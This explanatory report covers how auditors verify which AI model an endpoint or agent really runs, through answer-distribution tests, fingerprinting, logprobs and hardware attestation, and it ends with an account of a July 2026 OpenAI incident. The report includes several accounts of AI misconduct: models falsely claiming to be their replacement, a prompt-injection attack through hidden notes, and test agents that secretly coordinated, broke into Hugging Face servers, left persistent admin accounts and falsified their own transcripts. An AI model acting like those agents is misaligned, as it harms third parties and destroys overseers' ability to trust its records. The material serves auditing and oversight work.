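A model usually cannot look up which model it is. It produces a name from its training and its instructions, and either can make that name wrong without anyone intending to deceive. Training text contains a lot about popular chatbots. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (2024) gives this as the usual reason models direct users to another service's links and documentation, and the same cause probably explains many wrong names too. *STEMMA* (2026) used prompts designed to confuse models about their identity, and most of the models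 that named the wrong maker gave Anthropic, OpenAI or Google.

A system prompt can have the same effect. Cai and colleagues told three models that they were LLaMA, made by Meta, and all three became much worse at identifying themselves. A company that gives its customer assistant a brand name may cause the same errors by accident. Models can also misstate their identity in ways that look strategic. In a 2024 test by Apollo Research, some falsely claimed to be the model meant to replace them.

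### Comparing two sets of answers

It is better to compare the model's answers with those of a trusted copy than to rely on what the model calls itself. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) turned this comparison into a statistical test. The test looks for evidence against the null hypothesis that the supplier's endpoint (its address for one model) gives every possible answer with the same probability as the trusted copy.

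Suppose the reference model answers "A" to a question 60% of the time, and the endpoint answers "A" 40 times in 100. If both were the same model, the standard error (the typical size of chance variation) would be √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100), or about 4.9 percentage points. The 20-point gap is about four standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 10,000 audits. This assumes the auditor knows the 60% figure exactly. If that figure also came from only 100 answers, the gap would be about 2.9 standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly once in 250 audits.

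Longer answers are harder to compare, because a model rarely writes the same paragraph twice. Gao and colleagues therefore measured how similar the answers were. For two answers to the same prompt, they counted the positions at which both had the same token (a word or part of one), then calculated:

distance = average similarity within the reference's answers + average similarity within the endpoint's answers − 2 × average similarity between the two sets

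If two answers from the reference model match in 6 positions on average, two from the endpoint match in 8, and one from each match in 5, the distance is 6 + 8 − (2 × 5) = 4. When the models are identical, the three averages are about equal and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone can produce, the researchers repeatedly drew two sets of answers from the reference model and calculated the distance between them.

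They tried the test on models they had altered themselves, for example by compressing them or adding a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). The prompts were 25 snippets of Wikipedia for the model to continue, with an average of ten answers to each. With the false alarm rate set at 5%, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected a real change about three times in four. In a harder version of the test, it always detected a swap between different families of model, but detected swaps between some Llama models only about 75% of the time.

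In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models, whose weights (the numbers that make up a model) Meta had published. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the endpoints differed from Meta's versions, including all four of Perplexity's, some of which were further from Meta's versions than a different company's model would have been.

Only two of the nine suppliers, Fireworks AI and Together.ai, had disclosed optimisations that could change a model's answers. Together.ai had disclosed compression, but all its endpoints passed, so either the endpoints in the study didn't use compression or the test didn't detect it. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together.ai, which the paper declares as a conflict of interest.

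### Compression and partial substitution

Cai and colleagues looked for substitutions that such tests would miss. They trained classifiers to distinguish a model's text from that of its compressed version, and the classifiers did no better than guessing. Earlier researchers had used the same approach to tell different models apart with about 98% accuracy. Standard benchmarks were also little help in detecting compression. On one, a large Llama model scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.

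Model Equality Testing also performed poorly on compressed versions of smaller models, detecting them less than 20% of the time. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the answers that Gao and colleagues had released. A simple classifier almost perfectly separated an 8-bit version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama from the original, but failed on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. An auditor therefore can't assume a test that works on one model will work on a smaller one from the same family.

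A supplier can also substitute only some of its answers, which makes the substitution harder to detect. When Cai and colleagues replaced 20% of a large model's answers with those of a compressed version, the test flagged the endpoint about as often as it would have flagged an honest one. In the 60% example, if the substitute gives the answer "A" 40% of the time but handles only a fifth of requests, the overall figure falls from 60% to 56%. The gap is then 4 percentage points instead of 20, so the auditor needs about 25 times as many answers, or 2,500 instead of 100, for equally strong evidence.

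Checking that an endpoint's text exactly matches the reference's can flag honest suppliers, even with randomness turned off. Cai and colleagues tried this on two models with 100 prompts and never got an exact match between a commercial service and their own copy. They attributed the mismatches to differences in software and in how chips round numbers.

### Resellers used by researchers

Gao and colleagues mostly tested established companies. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, examined less transparent resellers, which they call shadow APIs. These services don't document where they send requests, and they sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, including in countries where the developers don't offer them. The researchers found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. Fifteen of the services were run by individuals whose identities couldn't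 be verified.

Zhang and colleagues tested eight models from each of three popular resellers. Their main tool, LLMmap, sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the closest match in a catalogue of known models. Of the 24 endpoints, 11 (45.83%) matched a different model from the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but unusually poorly.

How many of the 11 were real substitutions depends on the tool's error rate. On six endpoints that Zhang and colleagues built themselves, LLMmap raised false alarms in 3% of tests and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about one of 24 endpoints that were all serving the advertised model. But when Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *KBF*, ran LLMmap on 16 endpoints that they knew were serving the advertised model, it wrongly flagged five, which is equivalent to seven or eight out of 24. Fang and colleagues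 were promoting a rival method and used a different set-up, so their false-alarm rate may be too high, but it makes 45.83% look more like an upper estimate than a measurement.

Some of the matches are also odd. One reseller's GPT-4o-mini matched the full GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller wouldn't save money by supplying a more expensive model. Two resellers' GPT-5 endpoints matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, yet scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a difficult mathematics exam. A model that small should have done far worse, so it seems more likely that LLMmap misidentified the substitute. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that a substitute can perform like the original on standard tasks. Model Equality Testing also found that both endpoints' answers differed from OpenAI's, which is still good evidence that something had changed.

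Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the right model at all three resellers, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% there, compared with 83.8% on Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues guess that the resellers were running the real model with its reasoning reduced or turned off. A hospital that recorded only the model's name in its inventory would have had a correct entry but missed the drop in accuracy.

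### One-word answers and obscure facts

Newer tests use short answers, which makes them cheap enough to repeat often. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models in four languages for random choices, such as a number, colour or city. Models consistently favour particular answers instead of choosing randomly. When asked in English for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47. The study took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44.

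With all 40 combinations of question and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, the rate of both false alarms and misses at the threshold where the two are equal. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, it was 10.6%. These figures are probably optimistic for an audit, because the "honest" comparisons used two halves of the same batch of answers. The test was less accurate when the reference came from a different supplier. Bruckner also left out models whose hidden reasoning can't be turned off, which excludes some leading models.

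*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test much like the 60% example. The test asks five multiple-choice questions 50 times each, compares how often each option comes up, and combines the five results, giving most weight to the questions that show the clearest difference. An audit takes 250 requests, which cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents for the four models priced. For those four, the test made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time when each of 16 models in turn supplied the answers.

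That accuracy depends on the supplier using the same settings as the reference. When Miao and colleagues kept the right model but changed the settings, requests for a particular style or format of answer led the test to reject DeepSeek Flash in at least 99% of audits. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was more stable under minor changes, such as a neutral system prompt, but the test still rejected it in up to 31% of audits.

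Fang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by asking for obscure numerical facts that a model can barely recall or consistently gets wrong. Instructions may change which colour a model names as its favourite, but they probably won't change its wrong answer for the height of a minor mountain. The auditor first keeps only the questions that the reference model answers consistently, then repeats them to measure how often its answers change. Claude Opus 4.6 gave a different answer 4.3% of the time on 681 questions. To allow for chance, the test uses the upper 99% confidence limit of this rate, about 6.5%, and flags an endpoint whose answers differ from the reference model's significantly more often than that.

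The test detected all 155 substitutions that might have made commercial sense and raised no false alarms on 16 honest endpoints. A later round on 28 honest endpoints also produced no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 12%. Fang and colleagues then compared five methods on endpoints with different system prompts, levels of randomness and added documents:

| Method | False alarms, of 30 honest trials | Substitutions found, of 60 |
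|---|---|---|
| Obscure facts (Fang and colleagues) | 0 | 60 |
| Model Equality Testing | 29 | 60 |
| ZeroPrint, which slightly rewords prompts | 23 | 45 |
| LLMmap | 19 | 46 |
| IRIS, which asks for random choices | 6 | 48 |

The 29 false alarms make Model Equality Testing look slightly worse than it is. It tests whether two sets of answers differ at all, and a new system prompt does change the answers. But an auditor using it to check for a changed model would have wrongly accused nearly every honest supplier.

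An audit with obscure facts cost at most $0.24 for the original 16 models and $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, not counting preparing the questions. Fang and colleagues used it on 28 endpoints from six resellers and flagged seven, six of which were for Claude models. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, and two others were far beyond it, with disagreement rates of 43.8% and 47.9%.

They also found a link with price among seven resellers that offered Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price. The test flagged five of the cheap versions but only one of the expensive ones. Zhang and colleagues had found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, but their sample of 24 endpoints mixed several models and resellers. The comparison within each reseller is probably the better guide, though its sample is also small.

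### Models inside agents

A company that builds its own agent can test the API directly. If the agent is part of purchased software, the company may only be able to give it tasks and read its replies, which also depend on the agent's instructions and tools.

Siposova (2026), in *From Lab to Wild*, a study for the security vendor Lasso, tested how well LLMmap identifies a model running inside an agent. She built three agents (a customer service bot, an email assistant and a research assistant) and ran each on 13 models. LLMmap named the exact model in 24 of 39 tests without an agent and 20 of 39 with an ordinary agent, a difference that chance could explain. It succeeded 15 times when she told the agents to reply only in German, and only 7 times when she told them to hide their identity, follow a rigid format and use a tool every turn. LLMmap's confidence scores also stopped distinguishing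 right answers from wrong ones.

Siposova also had an AI agent question the other agents and guess which model each was using. When the models were running inside ordinary agents, it guessed correctly about 8% of the time. Across all its tests, 86% of its guesses were Claude or GPT, although nearly half the models were versions of Llama.

Other methods do better when they have examples of the agents' behaviour. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a classifier on the style and phrasing of known models. It identified the model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation, but it could identify only models included in its training data.

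An agent's actions can also be evidence of which model it uses. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes a tool called LIDAR that gives coding agents specially designed tasks and identifies each agent's model from how the agent solves them. LIDAR's developers tested it on 36 models. Other researchers have used the clicks and timings that a website records, or the commands that an attacking agent types into a decoy computer. These records are promising for an audit because a customer could collect them without relying on the agent's supplier.

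*Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) distinguishes between evidence about a model's family, its exact version, the endpoint and the routing of each request. An auditor who has good evidence that a coding agent uses some version of Claude still doesn't know whether every request goes to the version in the contract. It would help if the inventory listed the supplier's label, the latest test result and its date in separate fields.

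### Tests that use output probabilities

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, called logprobs, and small changes to a model usually alter them. Cai and colleagues considered them the strongest evidence available without special hardware, but found in March 2025 that 4 of 11 suppliers returned none. A supplier can also stop returning them at any time.

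*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that uses logprobs to detect unannounced updates. The test averages the logprobs for a single token over repeated requests and compares the result with earlier ones. It can detect a single step of further training and costs about a thousandth as much as earlier methods. Because it compares an endpoint only with its own earlier results, it would not reveal a substitute model that was already in place when monitoring began.

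If the model's weights are public, an auditor can also feed the supplier's text to a trusted copy and check whether the copy would have chosen the same tokens. *DiFR* (2025) does this while allowing for the small numerical differences that prevent exact matching. It distinguished models compressed to 4 bits from the originals almost perfectly within 300 tokens. An ordinary customer can't use this method on Claude or GPT, because their weights are secret.

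For those models, stronger checks need the supplier's help. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes TOPLOC, in which the supplier provides short codes derived from the model's internal calculations. A checker with access to the model can later repeat the calculations and compare the results with the codes. Hardware can also sign a statement of which software a machine has loaded. Both methods give better evidence than reading the model's output, but a supplier that is cheating has little reason to offer either.

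### What a difference doesn't prove

A failed test shows that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference's. The supplier may have served another model, added a system prompt or changed a setting. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of suppliers that claimed to serve the same model. In ten pairs, the suppliers' answers were further apart than those of the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. GPT-4's answers from Microsoft's Azure and from OpenAI differed almost as much as those of two different models typically do. An updated version, permitted compression or stored answers could explain such a gap, so it isn't enough to accuse Microsoft of fraud. A reseller might also have unknowingly passed on a mislabelled model from its own supplier.

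False alarms matter more when substitution is rare. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 endpoints serve the wrong model and an auditor uses a test with Bruckner's 7.3% error rate. The test would catch about 46 of the 50, but it would also flag about 69 of the other 950, so most of the flagged endpoints would be serving the right model. The auditor should repeat the test on another day and with a second method before accusing anyone.

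Naming the substitute is harder still, because a tool that finds the closest match in a catalogue can choose the wrong model when the real one isn't listed. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own, answered almost exactly like an open Qwen model. This is strong evidence that the two are closely related, but it can't show whether Writer served Qwen unchanged or trained it further in ways the questions didn't reveal.

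Suppliers could answer some of these questions, but the researchers mostly didn't ask. Zhang and colleagues didn't contact the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change their service. Gao and colleagues shared nothing with the suppliers before publication. Bruckner published the raw data so that companies could contest the findings, but didn't notify them first. It makes sense to keep an audit secret while it is running, but the researchers could have asked the suppliers for an explanation afterwards and published it. Some resellers now display "model verification passed" badges, which mean little unless the reseller says who ran the test and how.

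### Suppliers that recognise the test

All these tests work only if the auditor gets the same service as everyone else. Cai and colleagues describe a supplier that keeps a list of likely test questions, sends those to the genuine model and answers everything else with a cheap one. The auditor's results will then match the genuine model, no matter how many test questions the auditor sends. LLMmap's questions are public and fixed, so a supplier could block them with a simple text filter. A supplier could also fairly easily spot a customer who asks for a random number 50 times.

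Fang and colleagues therefore generate new questions for each reference model and can reword them as ordinary conversation. Rewording didn't reduce accuracy in their tests, but they don't claim the method works against a supplier that recognises every question. Bruckner suggests mixing the questions with normal traffic, and argues that a supplier able to imitate a model's answers to any everyday question would more or less have to run that model. The argument is convincing for all possible questions, but a supplier needs to imitate only the answers auditors check. According to *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, a study called GhostPrint showed that a supplier can train a weaker model to copy another model's fingerprint.

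A test that used the company's real work would be the hardest for the supplier to recognise. An auditor could choose a random sample of requests after the supplier has answered them, send the same requests to a trusted reference several times and compare the answers. The supplier could not have given those requests special treatment, because nobody had chosen them yet. The company would have to store the requests and show them to a second supplier, which may be unacceptable for medical or legal work. It would also need many examples of similar tasks, because the auditor can learn little from one answer to each request about the probabilities behind it.

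A company that buys directly from a model's developer has no independent copy to compare the model with, whereas a company that buys Claude from a reseller can compare it with Anthropic's. The direct customer can save the model's answers and test later whether the model has changed, but it has to take the developer's word for which model it was originally.

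## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and software that proves its identity

A model developer could give its customers evidence of what its servers are running by having the servers' chips sign a statement of the software they have loaded, called an attestation. Apple uses attestations in Private Cloud Compute, a service that answers AI requests too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. Before a phone sends any data to one of the service's machines, it checks the machine's attestation against a public list of software, so users don't have to trust what the machine's operators say is running. Users still have to place a lot of trust in Apple, which writes the software, certifies the machines and designed the chips in most of them.

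### Hashes, signatures and measured start-up

The kind of digital fingerprint described earlier is called a hash. SHA-256, a common type, produces a 256-bit code. It is designed to make it impractical to create two different files with the same code, so an auditor who has the expected hash can recognise the right file without storing a copy.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key signs a message, and anyone with the public key can check who signed it and that nobody has changed it since. In attestation, the private key stays inside a chip designed never to release it. A valid signature is then evidence that one particular chip signed the message.

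The chip also needs a reliable way to learn what the machine has loaded. A computer starts in stages, with a small program loading a larger one until the operating system and applications are running. In a chain of trust, each stage hashes the next one before running it. Intel describes servers that add each hash to a measurement in a separate security chip, which works roughly like this:

new measurement = hash of (previous measurement + hash of the next piece of software)

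If someone has replaced the operating system, the stage before it records the replacement's hash, and the final measurement comes out different. The replacement can't restore the expected value, because software can only add to the measurement until the machine restarts. But no earlier stage measures the first one, which manufacturers build into the hardware, so everyone who uses the chain has to trust them to have built it properly.

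The signature also doesn't show whether the software is acceptable. To find out, someone has to compare the measurement with a list of expected values, and the usefulness of the arrangement depends on who keeps that list.

### From a public log to a phone's request

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the design that the company introduced in 2024. In outline, a request depends on five steps:

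1. Apple adds the measurements of each production build of its server software to a public log.
2. When a machine starts, a security processor called the Secure Enclave loads a list of permitted code that Apple has signed and approved for that particular machine. Nothing else can run, and the list can't change until the machine restarts.
3. The machine produces a signed attestation of its software, tied to a public key for encrypting requests.
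4. The phone receives details of a small selection of machines. It checks each machine's certificate and looks for the attested measurements in the log.
5. The phone encrypts its request so that only the machines that passed can read it.

The encryption enforces the check. A machine running unlisted software could receive the encrypted request, but it wouldn't have a key to read it. The equipment that passes requests between the phone and the machines wouldn't have a key either.

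The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries, but outsiders could detect it if Apple removed one. In logs like this, each new entry usually includes a hash of the earlier ones, so deleting or editing an old entry changes the hashes in all later entries. To run a build that copied users' data, Apple would have to put that build's measurements in the log for phones to accept it, and the entry would remain there as evidence.

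Apple promises to publish each build's software within 90 days of the log entry, or when the relevant software updates become available, if that is sooner. Phones can accept a build as soon as its measurements are in the log, so a bad build could handle requests for up to 90 days before any outsider could examine it.

### How a machine gets its certificate

The log identifies approved software, but a phone also has to check that the server is genuine. Apple says that during manufacturing it lists each server's components and photographs them in high resolution, then seals the server and activates a tamper-detection switch. When the server reaches a data centre, several Apple teams check it again using data from independent sources, and an outside observer monitors the process. Apple issues a certificate for the keys in the server's Secure Enclave only after these checks.

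Apple's *SOC 3* report (2026), which contains an outside accounting firm's opinion on this process, adds some detail. Staff from three separate Apple teams must take part in each certificate session, which may cover thousands of machines. Every machine must pass five checks, and the software used in the session also compares its measurements with the public log. As a kind of completeness test, Apple also checks that its offline signing devices haven't issued certificates outside these sessions.

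The accountants concluded that Apple's controls worked effectively from May 2025 to April 2026. They didn't assess the performance or integrity of the AI services, or the physical security provided by three companies whose data centres house some of the machines. Their review period also ended before Apple extended the service to Google's data centres.

### The move to Google's data centres

At launch, the service ran entirely on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published on 8 June 2026, announced that some newer models would run on Google Cloud, using Nvidia's AI chips, Intel processors and Google's Titan security chip. Google Cloud describes Titan as the basis for trust in the rest of its infrastructure.

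Apple also keeps an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware in the service. InfoQ (2026) reads this as a sign that Apple has little trust in the infrastructure it rents, since Apple tracks each physical component itself instead of relying on Google's attestation. The ledger is close to the independent inventory described at the start of this report, because Apple, as the customer, keeps its own list of the machines its supplier runs. Apple doesn't say in its announcement whether outsiders will be able to read the ledger.

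For components that someone could use to steal data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two roots of trust from independent vendors. A root of trust is the hardware or key that the other checks in an attestation depend on. Because the vendors are independent, a flaw or a dishonest employee at one of them should not be enough to fake the whole attestation.

Apple also measures more of the machine than is usual. According to ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, confidential computing tries to limit the software a customer must trust to what runs inside a protected area of the machine, called an enclave. The cloud provider's operating system and hypervisor stay outside it. Apple uses this protection but also attests the software outside the enclave, in case the isolation fails. Apple planned to phase in the full protections during a preview in summer 2026, so the earliest users may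 have had less protection than the finished design is meant to provide.

### What outside researchers can inspect

In October 2024, Apple released a research environment that runs a version of the server software on an ordinary Mac. According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can use it to download each release, check that the log is consistent, send requests to demonstration models and modify the software to see how it behaves. Apple also published the source code of some components, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). Researchers have to study the rest as compiled programs, which are much harder to read.

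The environment imitates the Secure Enclave in software and uses an adapted start-up process. Researchers can therefore use it to find mistakes in the programs, but not to check whether a physical chip in a data centre works as Apple describes. For the Google part of the service, Apple has promised researchers access to live machines in a special research mode, which should help them check the hardware.

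Apple paid the security researcher Drinor Selmanaj $150,000 for finding a flaw that let someone alter a test machine without changing its attestation (Belfiore, 2026, *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple*). Cyber Security News explains in general terms that the attestation covered the installed software but not some changeable files that could affect what the software did. Selmanaj worked only in the research environment, so the finding isn't evidence that anyone altered a machine that handled users' requests.

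Apple fixed the flaw in release 5E290.3. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), an entry in the public register of security flaws, Apple describes a possible leak of sensitive information and a fix that improved validation. The description doesn't mention any change to what the attestation covers, so another flaw that let someone alter those files might also go undetected.

Apple's devices use anonymous tokens to show that they are allowed to use Private Cloud Compute. Researchers at Ohio State University stole tokens from one Mac and used them on another, according to Help Net Security's *Apple Intelligence flaw kept stolen tokens reusable on another device* (2026). They also found that the servers contained code for checking one type of token, but it was switched off by default. Apple paid a bounty for this finding too.

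The token theft didn't produce false information about which software a server was running, but it matters here because an inventory should also record whom each system works for. Apple designed its service to conceal that. The tokens don't identify a device, and an outside company's relay hides the sender's internet address. This protects users' privacy, but a company that copied the design for its own agents would find it harder to trace an agent's requests to a team or an employee.

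### What still depends on Apple

Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), an early review by a security firm, praised much of the design but argued that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple "effectively owns the attestation keys". If Apple issued a certificate for a key it had created outside a real Secure Enclave, whoever held the key could copy a measurement from the public log, sign it and run different software. The phone would accept the certificate as valid and the measurement would match the log, while a researcher studying the published software would find nothing wrong.

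Apple's main protections against this are the three teams, the outside observer and the check for unauthorised certificates. They make a secret certificate harder to issue, because more people would have to cooperate or make mistakes. But they are organisational controls, which a user can't verify with a phone. Apple also writes the phone software that makes the comparison.

The two independent roots of trust may make users less dependent on a single chip maker when Google's machines answer their requests than when Apple's do. In both cases, though, Apple alone decides which software is acceptable. The arrangement gives an outsider good evidence that Apple is running the software it has published, provided that Apple hasn't misused its keys, but much weaker evidence if Apple is determined to deceive outsiders.

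### A checker inside the program it checks

A similar problem arises on a smaller scale when one organisation's agent contacts another's, and the receiving organisation would like to know which model and instructions the calling agent is using. Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, propose a system that checks an agent's identity, certificate, configuration and permissions, and logs its actions. They tested it in a simulation of eight universities' administrative offices, although the attack trials used only two of them.

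The configuration check compares the agent's model, one of its tools and a hash of its system prompt with approved values. Nguyen and Husain tried to change each of these, with up to 75 trials per attack:

| Change to the agent | Attacks stopped without the check | Attacks stopped with it |
|---|---|---|
| Different model | 0% | 100% |
| Poisoned web-search tool | 81% | 100% |
| Altered system prompt | 27% | 100% |

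Without the check, many of the models refused to follow the poisoned tool's instructions, but nothing stopped a substitute model that did its job normally. The check takes less than a microsecond without the prompt hash, and the full set of checks takes about 174 microseconds for a request with one action, so leaving the check out would save little time.

In the experiment, however, the check ran in the same process as the agent. Nguyen and Husain say their comparisons were "not signed reports" and argue that a signature would have added nothing, because no separate party made the measurement. They also point out that the check can't guarantee anything if an attacker controls the computer. Software that took over the process could change the measured value, the approved value or the result of the comparison.

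The paper emphasises that its checks run outside the agent's model. This is an advantage because nobody can get an exception by persuading the model. But an agent that can run commands might still be able to alter a checker on the same machine.

The comparisons are fairly shallow too. The tool check compares the names of the tool's module and function, so malicious code that kept both names would probably pass. The model check appears to compare the configured model's name with the approved one. If so, it would miss a supplier that served a different model under that name. Statistical tests of the answers could help detect that. The check also runs only when a request first arrives, so agents that handle the request later may have a different configuration.

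Nguyen and Husain have also released a software package in which the calling agent's host sends a signed report. This is closer to Apple's design, but a compromised host can sign a false report. The results in the table come from the simulation, not the package.

Their log has a related weakness. Each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so the system detected when they changed an entry, but not when they deleted entries from the end, because nothing recorded how long the log should be. Anyone with the organisation's signing key could also write a new history that passed every check. Another organisation could detect both the deletion and the rewrite if it held a copy of the latest entry made before the tampering.

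### Tying a test result to one model

Attestation could also link a model to the safety tests it has passed. A developer might publish a good score for one model and then give customers another, or mix up two versions by mistake. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, June 2025) proposes running the test in an enclave that neither the developer nor the auditor can alter.

The developer sends the enclave an encrypted model and the auditor sends it an encrypted test, so neither has to show its material to the other. The enclave hashes both, runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes to the score. This statement then goes into a public log. When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, that enclave checks the model's hash against the log before loading it, and signs a statement linking the customer's prompt, the answer, the model and the score.

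A prototype on Amazon's cloud ran 500 prompts from each of three tests through a compressed version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. For comparison, an ordinary graphics chip ran a less compressed version.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
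| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| Graphics chip | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave cost about 2.2 times as much as the same number of ordinary cores and, by the prices in the table, about 48 times as much as the graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues give the second figure as 21.7, but that matches the cost of the four ordinary cores without an enclave. Most of the extra cost over the graphics chip comes from using an ordinary processor, so enclaves that include graphics chips should be much cheaper. The researchers expect an overhead of around five times, but they hadn't built that version, and the hardware they considered couldn't spread a protected model over several graphics chips.

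The overhead would be acceptable for an occasional audit but much too high for everyday use of a large model. The paper proposes letting a developer test a compressed model and deploy the original, with a signed statement that the compressed model was made from the original. It accepts the score as a valid approximation, but the two versions may behave differently, so I would treat the result as evidence mainly about the compressed one.

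Amazon makes the prototype's security hardware and runs the data centre, a double role much like Apple's. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several makers' hardware and letting each customer decide which result to believe. But every additional enclave receives the secret model and test, and a weakness in any one could leak both.

### Attackers with access to the machine

Enclaves encrypt their memory, partly to protect it from people with physical access to the machine, but this protection has failed on some server chips. Schnabl and colleagues cite BadRAM, a 2025 study by De Meulemeester and others, which showed that someone with access to a server's memory hardware could make the processor misidentify where it was storing data. On the affected AMD chips, this could undermine the attestation itself.

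AMD released firmware updates in response, though makers of server chips generally don't promise that these features will stop an attacker who can physically modify a machine. An update helps an auditor only if the machines have installed it. An attestation normally covers the firmware too, so the auditor can reject any machine that still runs the old version.

Attestation is likely to be more reliable when the auditor suspects an AI agent of deception than when the auditor suspects the organisation that runs it. The organisation owns the servers and can send a technician to modify them. An agent usually can't tamper with them unless it persuades a person to help or finds a weakness it can exploit through software.

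### What the agent does next

Even a perfect attestation describes only what a machine has loaded. An agent's behaviour also depends on the emails, web pages and files it reads afterwards. In one type of attack that Nguyen and Husain tested, an agent read notes containing hidden instructions. The models resisted 51% of these attacks with no checks and 52% with all four blocking checks. The agent had its approved model, tool and prompt throughout, so the configuration check had nothing to detect.

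Software added after a machine starts is another difficulty. Apple largely avoids it by preventing its machines from running such software. It also gives administrators no way to open a remote command line, and makes stored data unreadable at every restart. These rules suit a machine that answers a request and then discards the data, but a coding agent has to install packages and run programs it has just written. An auditor could measure each new program, but a script the agent had just written would not be on any list of approved software.

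A company could instead attest the parts that rarely change, such as the model server, the software that confines the agent and the program that records its commands, and rely on the record of commands for the rest. Apple's machines on Google Cloud already run models that choose which tools to use, but attesting those machines wouldn't cover what a tool did on another computer.

### Machines that never report

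A phone using Apple's service sends data only to machines that can prove what they are running. This keeps the user's data safe from other machines, so the phone doesn't need to know about them. An auditor needs to know about every machine, because one that sends no attestation may be running an unregistered agent.

Suppose a company's purchase records show 1,000 servers. Of these, 985 send valid attestations for approved software, five send valid attestations for unfamiliar software, and ten send nothing. A dashboard built from attestations alone would show 990 machines and five problems. The auditor can find the other ten only by comparing the attestations with the purchase records. Those servers might be broken, switched off, too old to support attestation, or running something that someone wants to hide. To find out, someone would have to visit them and perhaps scan their disks from outside.

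Certificates for individual chips help with this comparison. If a silent machine forwarded the auditor's request to an approved machine and returned its response, the certificate would identify the wrong chip. The auditor can also include a fresh random number in each request so that a machine can't reuse an old response. Both precautions fail if an attacker extracts a chip's private key, because the attacker can then sign a new response without running the approved software.

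The hardware list needs an independent check, since a server that someone bought through another budget might not be in the purchase records. A physical count, the data centre's power and network records, and bills for rented machines could each reveal it. Apple's public log can't provide this check because it lists software builds, not machines. Apple's hardware ledger lists machines, but only the Google servers that belong to the service. Apple doesn't need to list Google's other servers, but a company looking for unregistered agents has to consider any machine with a network connection and a working credential.

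## OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents falsified records

Attestation can show what software a machine loaded, but an auditor usually has to read the record of an agent's commands to learn what the agent did next. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI put false entries into such records. Outside investigators then had to reconstruct a week of activity by more than a thousand agents, partly from those records.

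### The message board and the attack

In early July, OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks discovered they could leave messages for each other on an internal server meant for installing software.

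Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

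According to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, but it had seen earlier signs. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an improvised message board. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

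On 20 July, OpenAI staff removed 22 administrator accounts that models had set up and shut down six groups of programs that models had started. An inventory that listed only agents would have omitted all of these, even though an administrator account can give an agent access long after its original task is over. Such an inventory would not have helped much here, because OpenAI had started the agents itself.

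### False entries in the transcripts

Of the investigators' roughly 1,300 transcripts, at least 96 (about 7%) contained a command or result that differed from what had happened on the machine. In one case, an agent issued a harmless command that should have printed one word, but the transcript shows a different word. All the false entries that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this, and they were obvious once someone looked. The investigators searched for transcripts in which an agent had used false entries to hide something important and found none.

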